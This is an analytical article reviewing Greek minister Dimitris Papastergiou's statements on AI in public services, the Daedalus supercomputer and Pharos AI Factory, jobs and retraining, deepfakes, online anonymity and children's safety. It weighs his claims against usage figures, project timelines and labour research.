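# Dimitris Papastergiou's public statements on AI's risks, opportunities and ethical use

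## The minister and his case for AI in public services

Dimitris Papastergiou is a Greek engineer and politician who has been minister of digital governance since 27 June 2023, in the government of Kyriakos Mitsotakis. His ministry manages gov.gr, the website where people in Greece get certificates and file declarations with the state. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* lists the ministry as central coordinator in Greece's blueprint for a national AI strategy. Papastergiou has talked about AI throughout his term, at conferences, in interviews and at EU meetings. He mostly presents it as an opportunity, first for the state and then for the economy, but he has also spoken about jobs, disinformation, children and ethics.

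He comes from Trikala, a city in central Greece, and studied electrical and computer engineering at the National Technical University of Athens. According to his speaker page for the Delphi Economic Forum, an annual conference, he and some colleagues built the first integrated website for the Trikala prefecture in 2001, and from 2007 he built more than 300 private renewable energy projects. He joined Trikala's city council in 2002 and was mayor from 2014 to 2023.

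"Artificial intelligence" was added to the ministry's title at the end of June 2025, two years into his term. The ministry has not used the new name consistently. The Ministry of Digital Governance and AI's *AIForum25* (2025), a notice from that November, uses it, but the July 2026 bill *Measures for Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* is still headed "Ministry of Digital Governance". The bill applies the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, which sets duties according to risk.

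He repeatedly mentions three projects in his speeches. mAigov is the AI assistant on gov.gr, which answers questions about official procedures. Daedalus is the national supercomputer, at Lavrio, south-east of Athens. Pharos, which runs on Daedalus, is the Greek "AI Factory", the EU's term for a centre that gives researchers and companies computing power, data and expertise for building AI.

Most of the record of his statements is short news reports and ministry releases. Reporters tend to quote a few sentences and paraphrase the rest. English quotations from him are usually translations, and some are rough. In iefimerida's *Papastergiou*, for example, he refers to "the national our supercomputer". Several reports are undated, so readers have to infer the date from clues in the text.

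### An assistant, and then much more

In his earliest statement, an interview summarised in Naftemporiki's *Papastergiou*, the new minister said he would present "the first version of gov.gr with Artificial Intelligence" within days, at the Thessaloniki International Fair. The page is undated, but he was looking ahead to the fair, a voucher scheme starting in September and his ministry's first bill in October, so the interview dates from late August or early September 2023. He also discussed cybersecurity, microsatellites and an €870 million programme for broadband in semi-urban and rural areas. He made no large claim for the AI version, which added a feature to a website that already worked.

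Papastergiou described the programme that feature was part of in a speech in Berlin, probably also in 2023. Business Daily's *Papastergiou* reports that he told the Smart Country Convention the government aimed to make people's dealings with state services fully digital by 2027. He said gov.gr offered 1,600 services and had 8.3 million adult users. The report looks back on "the last four years" of digital change, and the ministry took its present form in July 2019, so 2023 is the most likely year.

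By April 2024 he was claiming more for AI. The Delphi Economic Forum's 2024 page on him lists a session on 12 April titled "Demystifying AI for a more Efficient Public Sector", and Protothema's *Delphi Economic Forum* reports his remarks from that day. He announced that, from the following week, the assistant would begin to "do things" as well as answer questions. It would ask for a user's consent to produce a marriage certificate, for example, and deliver it to their gov.gr mailbox within seconds. He said AI was also very effective with large data sets, such as those held by health services, courts and the public sector in general. He added that Greece needs "not just to consume artificial intelligence, but to also produce." He dismissed fears of human extinction in passing.

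These claims need different evidence. Anyone can check the promised convenience of a certificate in seconds by timing how long it takes to get one. The value of analysing health and justice data depends on what the analysis finds and who acts on it. Producing AI is an economic aim whose results would take years to appear.

Papastergiou made his broadest claim for AI at EmTech Europe 2024, a two-day conference that *MIT Technology Review* held in Greece, where he said that the answer to any question is artificial intelligence. Parianos Typos quotes the line from a conversation with a *Kathimerini* journalist about how people deal with the state. In that context it is a slogan about bureaucracy, but it still raises high expectations. He also promised that the assistant would book appointments with public offices and tell people which pharmacies were on duty. His other examples included insurance,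 prescriptions, patients' health records and changing electricity supplier. Greek City Times reported that he announced a second assistant, for tourists, at another 2024 conference, the Digital World Summit Greece.

His fullest account of what all this requires comes from a conference at the Stavros Niarchos Foundation. There he called AI "a huge opportunity" that concerned everyone, not just universities and research centres, and he listed what Greece needed in order to take it:

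- data, for which the state was digitising 1.8 billion documents from the land registry, health, justice and urban planning;
- infrastructure, meaning Daedalus;
- talent, to turn data and computing power into something useful;
- energy to power the data centres;
- broadband.

iefimerida's report says only that he spoke "on Thursday". The assistant was already in daily use, and the procedures for acquiring Daedalus were still running. The state announced an open tender for the machine in June 2024, the date of Protothema's *How the super computer Daedalus will transform our lives* (2024), and was evaluating bids that November. The speech therefore most likely belongs to the second half of 2024 or the first months of 2025, though a slightly earlier date is possible.

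This is a sensible engineer's list, which treats AI as the last stage of a long public works programme, most of which Greece would have wanted anyway. At Delphi he had already said that the country did not need to build data centres constantly but did need to work out where their energy would come from, and how quickly its networks could become smart enough to use all its renewable power. The first item, data, is the hardest to pin down. At the Niarchos Foundation the figure was 1.8 billion documents across several fields. At a technology forum some time later he spoke of more than a billion pages of medical data alone. The ministry's review of the year, in Protothema's *The digital transformation of 2025 in Greece* (2025), gives more than 1.1 billion pages for justice, health, the land registry and immigration together. The first figure counts documents rather than pages, and the scope of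 the programme may have changed. But the totals don't show how much of the material is clean, searchable and legally usable for AI, which his argument depends on.

### Counting questions

Papastergiou usually cites usage figures as evidence that the assistant works. At the Niarchos Foundation he said it was answering 5,000 questions a day, and at EmTech Europe he put the figure at 300,000 "hits" a day. gov.gr's *New services* (September 2025) advertises more than 2.3 million chats. Digital Watch's *Greece advances digital transformation with AI, interoperability and cybersecurity measures* reports that he cited more than 4.4 million queries in 2026.

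The 300,000 daily hits can't all be questions, because at that rate the assistant would have reached 4.4 million in about fifteen days. A "hit" must be much smaller than a question, perhaps a single request to the server. The other figures are roughly compatible, since 5,000 questions a day comes to about 1.8 million a year.

But these usage figures all measure traffic. Someone who asks a question, gets a wrong answer, asks again and then goes to the office anyway adds two to the total. Evidence of better service would be the share of correct answers, the time from request to finished document, or the number of office visits avoided. Evidence of productivity would be staff hours per case before and after. He offered no such figures in these statements. The assistant may well be good. Many people try it, and the steady growth suggests that a fair number find it worth trying, but that supports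 much less than he claims.

gov.gr as a whole has firmer numbers. By June 2025 some 8.7 million people had used the site to obtain at least one document or submit a declaration, over nearly 358 million visits that ended that way. Those are finished transactions. They are also mostly the achievement of ordinary online forms, and Papastergiou himself credited the pandemic with helping the site to spread.

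His own remarks about certificates raise the awkward question of how much of the improvement needs AI. An assistant that produces a marriage certificate in seconds saves a trip to the registry, but the state already has a record of who is married. If one office could look up another's records, nobody would need the certificate. Papastergiou knows this. At Delphi he said the assistant would issue certificates "at least for the time being", with a law to abolish them in mind. At EmTech Europe he complained that public bodies kept data in silos, and added that some had existed only because they held such data. Legislation that Digital Watch described in 2026 introduces more than 800 new connections between government systems, and such connections would cut paperwork without any AI.

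Connected databases, however, do not help a person who doesn't know which procedure applies or who reads little Greek. Papastergiou said at the Niarchos Foundation that the mAigov assistant gives information officially in 25 languages and unofficially in about 100, and no web form does that. The assistant is therefore useful for helping people find and understand procedures, but the larger savings probably come from back-office work. By answering so many questions with "artificial intelligence", the minister makes it harder to see which of the two the public is getting.

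### Making AI in Greece

The other half of his case is that Greece should produce AI. Pharos, one of the first thirteen AI Factories in Europe, was launched in 2025 to support this. The forum's programme lists him in sessions at Delphi on 10, 11 and 12 April 2025 but does not include his remarks. On 15 April he spoke at the Pharos launch in the ministry's auditorium. Pharos is a €30 million, 36-month project, according to the release in Infocom (2025). Half the money comes from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the European body that co-finances supercomputers, and half from national funds. GRNET, the state company for research networks and computing, leads a group of universities, research centres and public bodies.

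The release gives examples of how the project could be used. A research centre could use anonymised health data and computing time on Daedalus to build tools that analyse medical images. A start-up and a university could use Greek texts and open language models from Pharos to build an assistant that explains administrative procedures. A small company could study satellite data to forecast natural disasters more precisely. These examples match the project's chosen fields of health, Greek language and culture, and sustainable development.

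Papastergiou said Pharos was meant to help the private and public sectors use AI together for the country's growth and to keep talented people in Greece, rather than to serve the public sector alone. At the Emerging Tech Forum of HETiA, the association of Greek emerging-technology companies, he called it a way to "democratise" AI by providing a common place for knowledge, data and computing power, in remarks published by Nextdeal. Small firms and university laboratories often have ideas but can't pay for the computing, and he wants the state to remove that obstacle.

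This treats digital sovereignty, a country's capacity to run and develop technology on its own terms, as an economic aim. At the inauguration of Daedalus in October 2026, the European Commission's Thomas Skordas spoke of "technological sovereignty and competitiveness" (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Papastergiou has instead emphasised who gets to build things. News.gr's *Daedalus* (2026) carried comments he had made to the Athens-Macedonian News Agency a few days earlier. He said that many universities, research bodies and businesses had tried something on a small scale and now wanted room, time and free computing to train their models, and that Pharos would invite them in.

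Greece would gain only partial independence. Daedalus contains over 2,000 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, and its manufacturer, HPE, assembled it at a factory in the Czech Republic, according to ANA-MPA's *DAEDALUS* (2026). For voice services, the government has signed a memorandum with ElevenLabs. Greece decides who uses the machine and for what, which matters a great deal when the data are medical records, but it does not make the parts, and Papastergiou has not said that it should. He can fairly promise only Greek models and applications on imported hardware, and whether they appear depends on who gets access to the machine and when.

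### Daedalus and its timetable

In November 2024 two members of parliament from PASOK, the centre-left opposition party, sent Papastergiou a written question, PASOK's *Delays in the Recovery Fund's Digital Projects and Risk of Losing Funding* (2024). The Recovery Fund is the EU's post-pandemic investment money, and it comes with a deadline. Citing press reports, the two said that about a quarter of the digital projects were at risk, that 30 to 40 had not gone out to tender, and that projects worth about €1.5 billion still lacked contracts. They named Daedalus among those "in the red". They asked what the ministry would do to speed things up and what its plan was for the troubled projects.

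Three days before the question, Stavros Asthenidis had voiced the same worry as the opposition. He heads Information Society, the state agency that carries out many of these projects, and he said that any project without a contract by March 2025 would be very hard to complete. Infocom (2024) reported that he expected about 90% of the Recovery Fund projects to finish if nothing went wrong, while his agency thought that around ten projects, worth €50 million, might never go to tender.

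Two state bodies replied. GRNET (2024) wrote on 22 November that Daedalus was on schedule. It said it was evaluating the bids, expected to sign a contract early in 2025 and would complete the project within 12 months, with the part financed by the Recovery Fund taking only the first eight. It added that any delays in its projects were always due to outside factors. Information Society reported on the other projects on 2 December. A customer-service system for the public sector had been under contract since May 2023. A project to help public bodies comply with data protection law had lost its funding when an earlier EU programme ended, and nobody had found new money. Of 19 civil protection projects assigned to the agency, one was complete. The PASOK members had first asked how the ministry would speed things up. Information Society replied that this was outside its responsibilities, and GRNET's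 letter dealt only with Daedalus.

PASOK returned to the subject in May 2025 with *Implementation, Progress and Evaluation of the Digital Transformation Projects* (2025), this time citing the European Court of Auditors. The Court had found serious weaknesses in how Recovery Fund digital projects set targets and monitored progress, which is similar to the problem with counting questions.

Daedalus has fallen behind the schedule Papastergiou gave the HETiA forum, where he said the machine would be ready "at the end of 2025 or early 2026". Nextdeal's report of his remarks is undated, but he spoke after Pharos was announced and before the end of 2025, which fits spring 2025. He gave good reasons for finishing on time, since there was a Recovery Fund deadline to meet and people needed time to test the systems, train and find the faults. Naftemporiki also gave early 2026 as the expected date. Millet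 News' *Greece accelerates digital transformation in 2025* later said operations would begin in spring 2026, and in March 2026 the news agency reported that installation at Lavrio was due in the summer.

The prime minister inaugurated Daedalus on 19 October 2026. Vasilis Dounis (2026) reported that day in *Supercomputer Daedalus* that the first users would get access gradually during December, once GRNET had finished configuring the machine. Papastergiou's argument depends on when researchers can use it, and by that measure the project is between nine months and a year behind the date he gave, and GRNET's assurance of November 2024 did not hold.

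A delay like that is unremarkable for a first national machine of this size, and the machine is close to what the government promised. Its measured speed is 85.69 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), against a planned 89. It entered the TOP500, the ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, in 31st place in June 2026 and stood 23rd in the companion ranking for energy efficiency. The budget is €58.9 million, of which €36 million is EU support, according to Skordas. PASOK was right that the timetable was in trouble, but the fear that Greece would end up without its supercomputer has not come true.

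By October 2026, Papastergiou was talking about the next expense, which was running the models that Daedalus is meant to train. He explained that a trained model needs somewhere to run every day, for as long as people use it. "Artificial intelligence is not a cheap story," he said. The tender for a second machine, at Kozani in northern Greece, was to begin that month. It would be as powerful as Daedalus and mainly for running models. Until it is ready, models can run on equipment that Pharos already has.

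## Jobs, skills and the comparison with earlier industrial revolutions

Papastergiou listed talent among the things Greece needs for AI, and most of his statements about work start from that need. He accepts that AI will end some jobs but expects it to create others, and he thinks the state should train people for the new ones. He has held this view since at least May 2024, though he has acknowledged more danger at some times than at others.

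### From "social sensitivity" to the farrier

At the Digital World Summit Greece that May, he said AI might eliminate certain jobs but would also create opportunities, according to Greek City Times. "Technology needs social sensitivity," he said. "You shouldn't go forward so fast without looking back." He called for retraining and for universities to update their programmes.

Later that year he spoke at the Economist Government Roundtable, an annual conference in Athens. According to trikalaview.gr, he wanted special care for people close to retirement, new skills for younger people and new curricula at universities. In an article for the newspaper *Apogevmatini*, Papastergiou wrote that many people felt the world changing quickly and feared being "left behind". He pointed to a €62.5 million call that would train thousands of workers in fields such as AI. The article is undated, but he probably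 wrote it in autumn 2024, because he refers to an upcoming signing in mid-November and to Greece's bid for an AI Factory.

At the 2025 Roundtable, Papastergiou shared a panel with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. ANA-MPA's *Papastergiou, Fukuyama discuss dangers of 'agentic' AI* paraphrases him as saying that every industrial revolution had raised the fear of redundancy, though this one might be a more extreme case. He added that it was "up to us" to keep AI for jobs that people find tedious or can't do as accurately.

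Papastergiou's fullest statement on work is a video address of 18 November 2026 to the annual conference of ELSEKEK, the association of companies that run Greek vocational training centres. According to a news agency report carried by iefimerida, he called AI the "great accelerator" of the age. In response to fears of job losses, he described an American farrier watching Henry Ford's first cars appear 130 or 140 years ago. He said people had similar fears about industrialisation, personal computers and the internet. He granted that AI is developing much faster than any of these, but held that the basic rule is the same: technology changes occupations and creates a need for specialists whom employers can't find. In Greece alone, he said, the technology sector was short of tens of thousands of specialists.

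### What the argument needs

Papastergiou has not set this out as a formal argument, but for it to work, four things have to be true:

- earlier technologies created enough new work to replace what they destroyed;
- AI resembles them closely enough for that to happen again;
- people can choose which tasks to hand over;
- retraining can keep pace.

Job cuts, changes to tasks and unfilled vacancies are also separate quantities. A bank cuts a job when it dismisses a clerk, changes a task when it gives another clerk software that drafts letters, and has an unfilled vacancy when it can't find a data engineer. All three can happen at one bank in the same month, so evidence about vacancies or tasks doesn't measure how many jobs have been lost.

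### The farrier and the horse

The historical record supports Papastergiou's view on total employment. Cars destroyed most of the farrier's trade but created work for mechanics, drivers and road builders. In a 2023 interview with Maayan Arad for the London School of Economics, the Nobel laureate economist Christopher Pissarides said that the need to deal with new technologies would itself lead to new jobs and demand for new skills.

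But total employment is a poor measure of how the farrier fared. The new jobs may appear years later, in another town, and go to the next generation. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), described how British real wages stagnated in the early nineteenth century while profits took a growing share of national income. Workers did eventually gain from the industrial revolution, but the farrier story leaves out how long that took, which matters to someone who is 45 when the change begins.

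The comparison between AI and older machines is harder to defend. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, disputed it at Delphi in April 2025 in an interview with the chief editor of To Vima's International Edition (ot.gr, 2025). He said that virtually all past technologies were tools that helped people do a task better or faster, whereas AI could in some cases replace human labour altogether. When Ford's car, the minister's own example, replaced the horse, farriers lost their customers but still had manual skills and judgement that other employers would pay for. Horses had no other work to move to, and Graylin worries that some workers are now in the same position.

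Nobody can settle that by analogy, but Papastergiou's concession that change is faster this time weakens his case. Much of the adjustment to older technologies happened between generations, as farriers retired and their children chose other trades. If a change that once took forty years takes ten, far more people have to switch trades mid-career. Papastergiou kept the same rule without explaining why it should still hold at the faster pace.

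### Choosing which tasks to hand over

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and AI affects some tasks more than others. The European Training Foundation's *AI @ work* (2025), a set of slides from the EU agency for skills and training abroad, shows how much this matters when measuring a job's exposure to AI. One method starts from the abilities a job requires. Primary school teachers need to speak and understand language well, abilities that language models also have, so this method puts them at the 77th percentile for exposure to such models. Another method scores each task for automatability. It gives preparing lesson plans 0.60 and teaching children individually and in groups 0.30, and it puts teachers at only the 43rd percentile.

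Estimates of how many jobs are "at risk" depend heavily on the method used. At Delphi in 2026, the deputy labour minister, Kostas Karagkounis, said that around 27% of jobs were at increased risk of automation, particularly routine ones. To Vima reported that he expected many of them to evolve rather than disappear. This expectation is compatible with Papastergiou's view and may well be right for most of those jobs.

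Papastergiou's rule for dividing the work is less reassuring than it sounds. Tedium is a sensible test, since few people would fight to keep the dullest part of their job, though some are paid mainly to do it. The accuracy test protects no particular job, because if people should hand over whatever AI does more accurately, they will have to hand over more as AI improves. At the same 2025 event, he said that AI does what it has learned faster than people and possibly more accurately. In 2024 he also argued that removing the human factor from public tenders makes them more transparent. That may be a good policy against corruption, but it too reduces the work left for people.

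It is also unclear who "us" refers to. In a private firm the employer usually decides, under pressure from competitors who cut costs. Governments can influence that decision through labour law or collective bargaining, but he mentioned neither in these remarks. His own ministry has more control over the public sector. At the land registry, for instance, AI supports the recommendation in the legal check of contracts, according to the Ministry of Digital Governance's *Reply to Question 2475*, sent to parliament in June 2026. This is the kind of changed task he favours, but the reply doesn't address whether the registry will need as many people to do the checking.

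### Jobs lost so far

Greek employment figures show no sign of mass displacement. In Newsbomb's *Kerameus*, labour minister Niki Kerameus reported unemployment of 8.2%, a 17-year low, and 188,000 new jobs in the first ten months of 2025. These totals can hide losses in particular occupations, because hotels may be hiring while offices are not. In June 2026, Tasos Oikonomou, writing for iefimerida, still treated it as an open question whether AI had begun to eliminate jobs in Greece.

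In a ManpowerGroup survey for the third quarter of 2026, which HuffPost Greece covered in July, 53% of Greek employers said AI tools had already improved productivity, and 49% said that upgrading their workers' skills had contributed substantially. The second figure gives some support to the minister's faith in training, though it is based on employers' opinions rather than measurements. According to an automatically generated summary above the article, 19% expected to reduce staff because of economic pressure and restructuring. Those reasons don't show whether AI played a part.

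The better evidence comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers, while employment of more experienced people in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

The result doesn't prove that AI is the cause, and it isn't a sign of general unemployment. The evidence so far supports Papastergiou on that second point. But firms may be adjusting by not hiring, which is easy to miss because nobody loses a job. The clearest signs of trouble are among people who have just finished acquiring skills, a group he has worried about less. He reserves special care for people near retirement and tells the young to acquire skills.

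### A shortage of specialists, and the clerk

In November Papastergiou responded to the worry about lost jobs by pointing to unfilled ones. His literal words in Greek were that tens of thousands of jobs "are missing" in technology, but the context makes clear that he meant people to fill them. The news agency's report doesn't give a source for the number or break it down by occupation.

Suppose Papastergiou is right about the shortage, and a municipality no longer needs a 50-year-old registry clerk while a company in Athens is looking for a cloud engineer. The clerk could move into that work only if she could learn it, had something to live on while learning, and then found a company willing to hire a 52-year-old beginner. Most displaced clerks would more plausibly look for other office or sales work, and a shortage of engineers is not evidence of how many of those jobs there will be.

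There are also too few vacancies for the workers who could lose their jobs. Greece has a little over four million people in work, so 27% of jobs is more than a million. If only one in ten of those disappeared, over 100,000 people would need new work, more than "tens of thousands" of vacancies could absorb even if every one of them could become a specialist. Some technology jobs are also exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment was falling for some workers, including young software developers.

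Greece may not be short of qualified people. In September 2026 the newspaper *Makedonia* headlined its report on a study by the research organisation diaNEOsis with the claim that Greece produces many graduates but not enough jobs that require specialisation. Some months before the November speech, Euro2day reported that Papastergiou himself had said that AI needs talent and that in Greece "that talent is widespread".

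These claims can all be true. Greece may have plenty of capable graduates, too few with the skills technology firms want, and too few good jobs to keep those who have them. But the remedy depends on which problem is largest. New curricula help if skills are lacking, but if jobs are scarce or pay too little, more training will mostly go to people who then emigrate. In that case, Pharos and Daedalus would do more good by helping firms grow.

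### Can retraining keep pace?

Papastergiou asked universities to change their programmes in May 2024, asked again at the Roundtable that year, and in November 2026 was still calling for educational content to adapt immediately. This is partly outside his control, since universities write their own curricula. It is also inherently slow, since a student who entered a four-year degree in autumn 2024, on a programme revised that summer, would graduate in 2028. The European Training Foundation's *What to do when policies lag behind?*, on a panel in Turin in April 2026, similarly describes AI as moving quickly and training systems as adapting slowly.

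Short courses are faster, and Greece has run many of them. Karagkounis said at Delphi that the labour ministry's programme for digital and green skills had reached nearly 580,000 people. Euro2day's *Kerameos* reports that more than 738,000 people have improved their skills, a total that may cover other programmes or a later date. The €62.5 million call that Papastergiou cited in 2024 is small by comparison, since it would pay for 62,500 people if training cost €1,000 each.

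Like his counts of questions to mAigov, the totals measure only participation. The argument depends on how many trainees kept a job or found a better one, and how many came from occupations that AI threatens. A software engineer who takes a course in machine learning counts the same as a typist who learns to use a spreadsheet. The economist Eve-Angeline Lambert, in BETA's *Job market* (2025), expected that people in low-skilled, routine jobs erased by AI would find it hard to retrain. These are the people who most need retraining. Papastergiou told the ELSEKEK conference that programmes should be targeted and measurable. This was a useful demand to make of an audience that makes its living from training, but he named no measure.

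### Support beyond training

His one proposal for workers whom training may not reach is "special measures" for people close to retirement. In November 2026 he said these people may struggle to learn new technological skills, and that the state had a responsibility to support them so that they don't end up outside the labour market. He had asked for special care for the same group at the 2024 Roundtable, but more than two years later he still hadn't said what the measures would be. Since he wants to keep these people in the labour market, he may mean help to stay in work, such as a wage subsidy or protection from dismissal, rather than an early pension, but that is a guess.

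The June 2026 reply to parliament describes a free guide called "Artificial Intelligence for All", training for civil servants and a community of AI experts in public administration, but it lists nothing for people who lose their jobs. The omission proves little, because the member of parliament had asked about Greece's low rankings in AI and productivity, and because the labour ministry is responsible for unemployment benefit and pensions. At that ministry, Kerameus has at least raised the question of funding. In Euro2day's *Kerameos on four-day work* she said that once machines perform certain tasks, the country will have to redefine social security contributions.

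Workers in their forties and early fifties finished their education long before any new curriculum and are too young for measures aimed at people about to retire. Papastergiou has promised them digital skills, so that they don't feel they are "missing the train", but he has not promised income while they retrain or compensation if their next job pays less.

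## Disinformation, online identity and the protection of children

Papastergiou worries that online platforms spread fabricated content, that people believe whatever an AI model tells them, and that children come to harm online. He often raises all three in one answer, but a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, a fake video can fool a voter who has never used a chatbot, and a child can become dependent on a chatbot even if all its answers are true.

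Papastergiou's earliest reported remarks on children date from December 2024, his earliest on deepfakes and bots from 2025, and his earliest on misplaced trust in AI from April 2026.

### Deepfakes and elections

At the 2025 Economist Government Roundtable, Papastergiou said he was concerned about "the quality of democracy", especially in countries holding elections. According to ANA-MPA, he cited cases in which AI tools had tampered with voters' opinions through bots (accounts run by software) and deepfakes (video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show something that didn't happen). The agency didn't identify the cases.

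In a well-known case, people shared a fake recording two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second. Nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, but there was little time to correct it before people voted.

Greece is due to hold a national election in 2027. On 24 April 2026, Papastergiou joined Pavlos Marinakis, the government spokesman, on a panel at Delphi on AI and "the Battle for Truth in the Digital Age". The moderator asked how a state can slow disinformation that spreads faster than official denials. According to Ellada24, Papastergiou blamed the platforms, saying they let fabricated content through even when they can tell it is fake, because they make money from it. He argued that Europe had to force them to stop because no country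 could do it alone.

Papastergiou has good reason to say that platforms profit from fakes, since they sell advertising and sensational fakes attract attention. His claim that platforms can recognise fakes is more doubtful, and he offered no evidence for it. A large fine should change platforms' behaviour if they recognise fakes and leave them up, but if they often can't recognise them, it will push them to delete satire and genuine footage to be safe.

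His case for acting through Europe is stronger. A platform might leave Greece, a market of ten million people, rather than redesign its service, but it would hardly leave the whole EU. The EU also already has common rules for platforms, which limit what Greece can add by itself.

Marinakis disagreed about the main danger before an election. He told the panel that deepfake video worried him less than an unsigned article or anonymous account spreading a story about a candidate that nobody can quickly disprove, which can be done without AI.

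### Complaints and labels

Papastergiou also described what victims can do now under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms must handle illegal content and systemic risks. They can contact EETT, the Greek telecommunications regulator, which then notifies the platform. He said this works relatively quickly but still more slowly than the news spreads.

Suppose a candidate finds a fake video of herself on the Friday evening before a Sunday election. She has to write a complaint, EETT has to read it and pass it on, and the platform has to decide what to do. Even if each step takes only a few hours, thousands of people may have seen the video by then and other accounts may have posted copies. That is a good reason for platforms to catch fakes before they spread. But a filter that acts within minutes leaves no time to hear from anyone first, and Papastergiou didn't discuss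 how to correct its mistakes.

His account of the DSA was also incomplete. Anyone can report illegal content directly to a platform, and the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, under the European Commission's supervision. Europe therefore already has some of the power he was asking for, though it is harder to judge how well the Commission uses it. EETT is also not the only Greek regulator involved. Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, lists the broadcasting regulator as responsible for protecting minors from threats to their safety, and the data protection authority as responsible for their personal data.

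Papastergiou called for regulation of AI-generated content so that users can see that AI made it. This was close to a call to apply existing law, because the AI Act already included such a duty, then due to take effect from August 2026. Under the Act, companies that build generative systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them.

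Labels are useful when the publisher is honest, as with an advertisement or a news illustration, but someone who fakes a candidate's confession will try to remove the label. Readers who get used to seeing labels may even trust an unlabelled fake more.

### "We have deified the technology"

The panel's opening question was whether AI would bring more truth or more misinformation. "We have deified the technology," Papastergiou replied. He said that people's total acceptance of what AI models provide had already led to many false conclusions, and that people, especially young children, needed help to look beyond summaries.

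This problem can arise without anyone lying or any platform putting profit first. A student who copies a wrong date from a chatbot misleads himself, and neither EETT nor a label would help, because he already knows that AI wrote the answer. Papastergiou said at the 2025 Roundtable that the first thing to examine was the data people supply to AI, and later, at Delphi, he turned to what people do with the answers.

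His remedy was essentially education, which is reasonable but slow. A more direct step would be to publish how often mAigov, his ministry's assistant, is wrong and on which subjects. This would teach people more about how far to trust AI than a general warning.

### What he means by ending anonymity

"We need to end anonymity," Papastergiou told the same panel. He then narrowed the demand: people could still write under a pseudonym, but it should be possible to identify them if a legal issue arose. Three terms help to show what he was proposing:

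- anonymity means that nobody can connect the words to a person;
- pseudonymity means that readers see an invented name and don't know whose it is;
- traceability means that someone, such as a platform or a court, can connect the account to a person.

Papastergiou would let users stay pseudonymous to their readers but would make every account traceable, so his slogan sounds harsher than his plan. The plan would still be a large change, because he wants platforms to be able to identify every user reliably. Many accounts today leave only clues, such as a phone number or an internet address, which investigators can sometimes follow.

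He gave his reasons to the news site Euractiv at the same forum. Tech Newsday's *Greece pushes plan to end anonymous social media accounts* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone can "carry out character assassination without facing any consequences". The Online Citizen's *Greece advances plan to link social media accounts to real identities* (2026) adds that he saw many technical ways to verify users and expected platforms to resist, because their business often relies on large numbers of accounts. He also cited ancient Greece, where citizens gave their opinions openly and by name.

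That was true of speakers in the Athenian assembly. But Athenians voting to exile a politician scratched his name on a piece of pottery without adding their own, and jurors in the fourth century BC voted by secret ballot. They evidently thought some judgements needed protection from powerful people.

### A whistleblower and a defamer

Suppose an accountant at a public hospital writes under a pseudonym that the director is paying a relative's company for equipment that never arrived. On the same platform, another pseudonymous account posts a fake recording of a candidate asking for a bribe. Papastergiou's rule requires both users to have proved who they are. The candidate goes to a prosecutor, who obtains the name of the person behind the recording, and that person has to answer for it. Papastergiou wants this result, although it will probably come after the election.

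The hospital director can also file a defamation complaint with a prosecutor. That creates a legal issue for the accountant before anyone has established that she is telling the truth. If a complaint is enough to reveal her name, she could lose her job before a court examines the invoices. She is much safer if a judge must first find the complaint well founded and hear her lawyer's objections without learning who she is. Papastergiou did not say which of these rules would apply.

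The defamer could evade the rule by renting someone else's verified account or working from a country where Greek prosecutors have little reach, which the accountant is unlikely to do. The rule would be most effective against people who insult others on impulse and less effective against organised campaigns, which are the greater threat to an election.

Digital-rights campaigners similarly warn that limits on anonymity discourage whistleblowers, activists and ordinary users from speaking, according to The European Conservative's *Greece Moves To End Online Anonymity as Part of Social Media Crackdown*. Privacy advocates also warn of surveillance, data breaches and self-censorship. The legal article *Virtues and Perils of Anonymity* (2014) describes anonymity as letting people speak when revealing their identity would compromise their ability to do so. Greek journalists, who usually sign their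 work, told Human Rights Watch of a pervasive climate of censorship and self-censorship, and people without a newspaper's backing have more reason to keep quiet.

Leading German politicians already wanted to remove online anonymity after the attack in Halle in 2019, Fortune (2019) reported, and civil society groups objected then too. South Korea tried something close to Papastergiou's plan. From 2007 it required large websites to verify users' identities but let users post under pseudonyms. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two popular sites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down. The court saw no fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign websites. An EU-wide rule would be harder to escape than a national one, but it would put far more people's identities at risk in a breach.

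The Greek government has answered only part of this. Marinakis said at Delphi that anyone who isn't breaking the law has nothing to fear. The accountant has broken no law, but she fears her employer. According to Ellada24, Prime Minister Mitsotakis argued that identification would protect journalists, activists and politicians whom anonymous accounts target. That is a fair point, because abuse also silences people, but it leaves open how the government would protect a journalist's anonymous source.

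Little legislation has followed, and neither Greece nor the EU appears to have passed a general duty to identify users. In April 2026 the government had no timetable for legislation, and To Manifesto reported that the justice minister, Giorgos Floridis, wanted a broader European framework first. Marinakis was still calling for users to be identified in July, SBC TV reported. In November the justice ministry prepared a bill with heavy fines for large platforms and a new tool for prosecutors investigating online crime, according to iefimerida. That tool might help catch people who defame others online without making every user register.

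### Children, from screens to AI companions

Papastergiou's earliest known remarks on children come from a December 2024 speech in Paris on AI governance, which Infocom published. Speaking about screen addiction, he said the big providers must understand that minors use their services, even when those minors falsely claim to be over 18, and must not show them unsuitable or addictive content. He wanted children to put down their devices and relearn "how to talk, play, read, feel and love". He added that feelings and empathy distinguish people from AI.

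He returned to the subject at the Star Forum. The speech was probably in early 2025, since he mentioned the recent signing of the Daedalus contract. According to the AMNA news agency, he spoke of "responsible Artificial Intelligence" and measures against children's internet addiction in the same sentence. In both speeches he was discussing AI, but the harm he described came from screens and social media.

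By October 2026 he was worried about AI itself. He told the Athens-Macedonian News Agency that it was very dangerous for a child to be able to ask an AI model anything and get any answer. On 1 December, at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels, he spoke about chatbots and AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Dounis paraphrases him as saying that their risks go beyond harmful content and now include emotional dependence and effects on children's mental wellbeing and social relationships.

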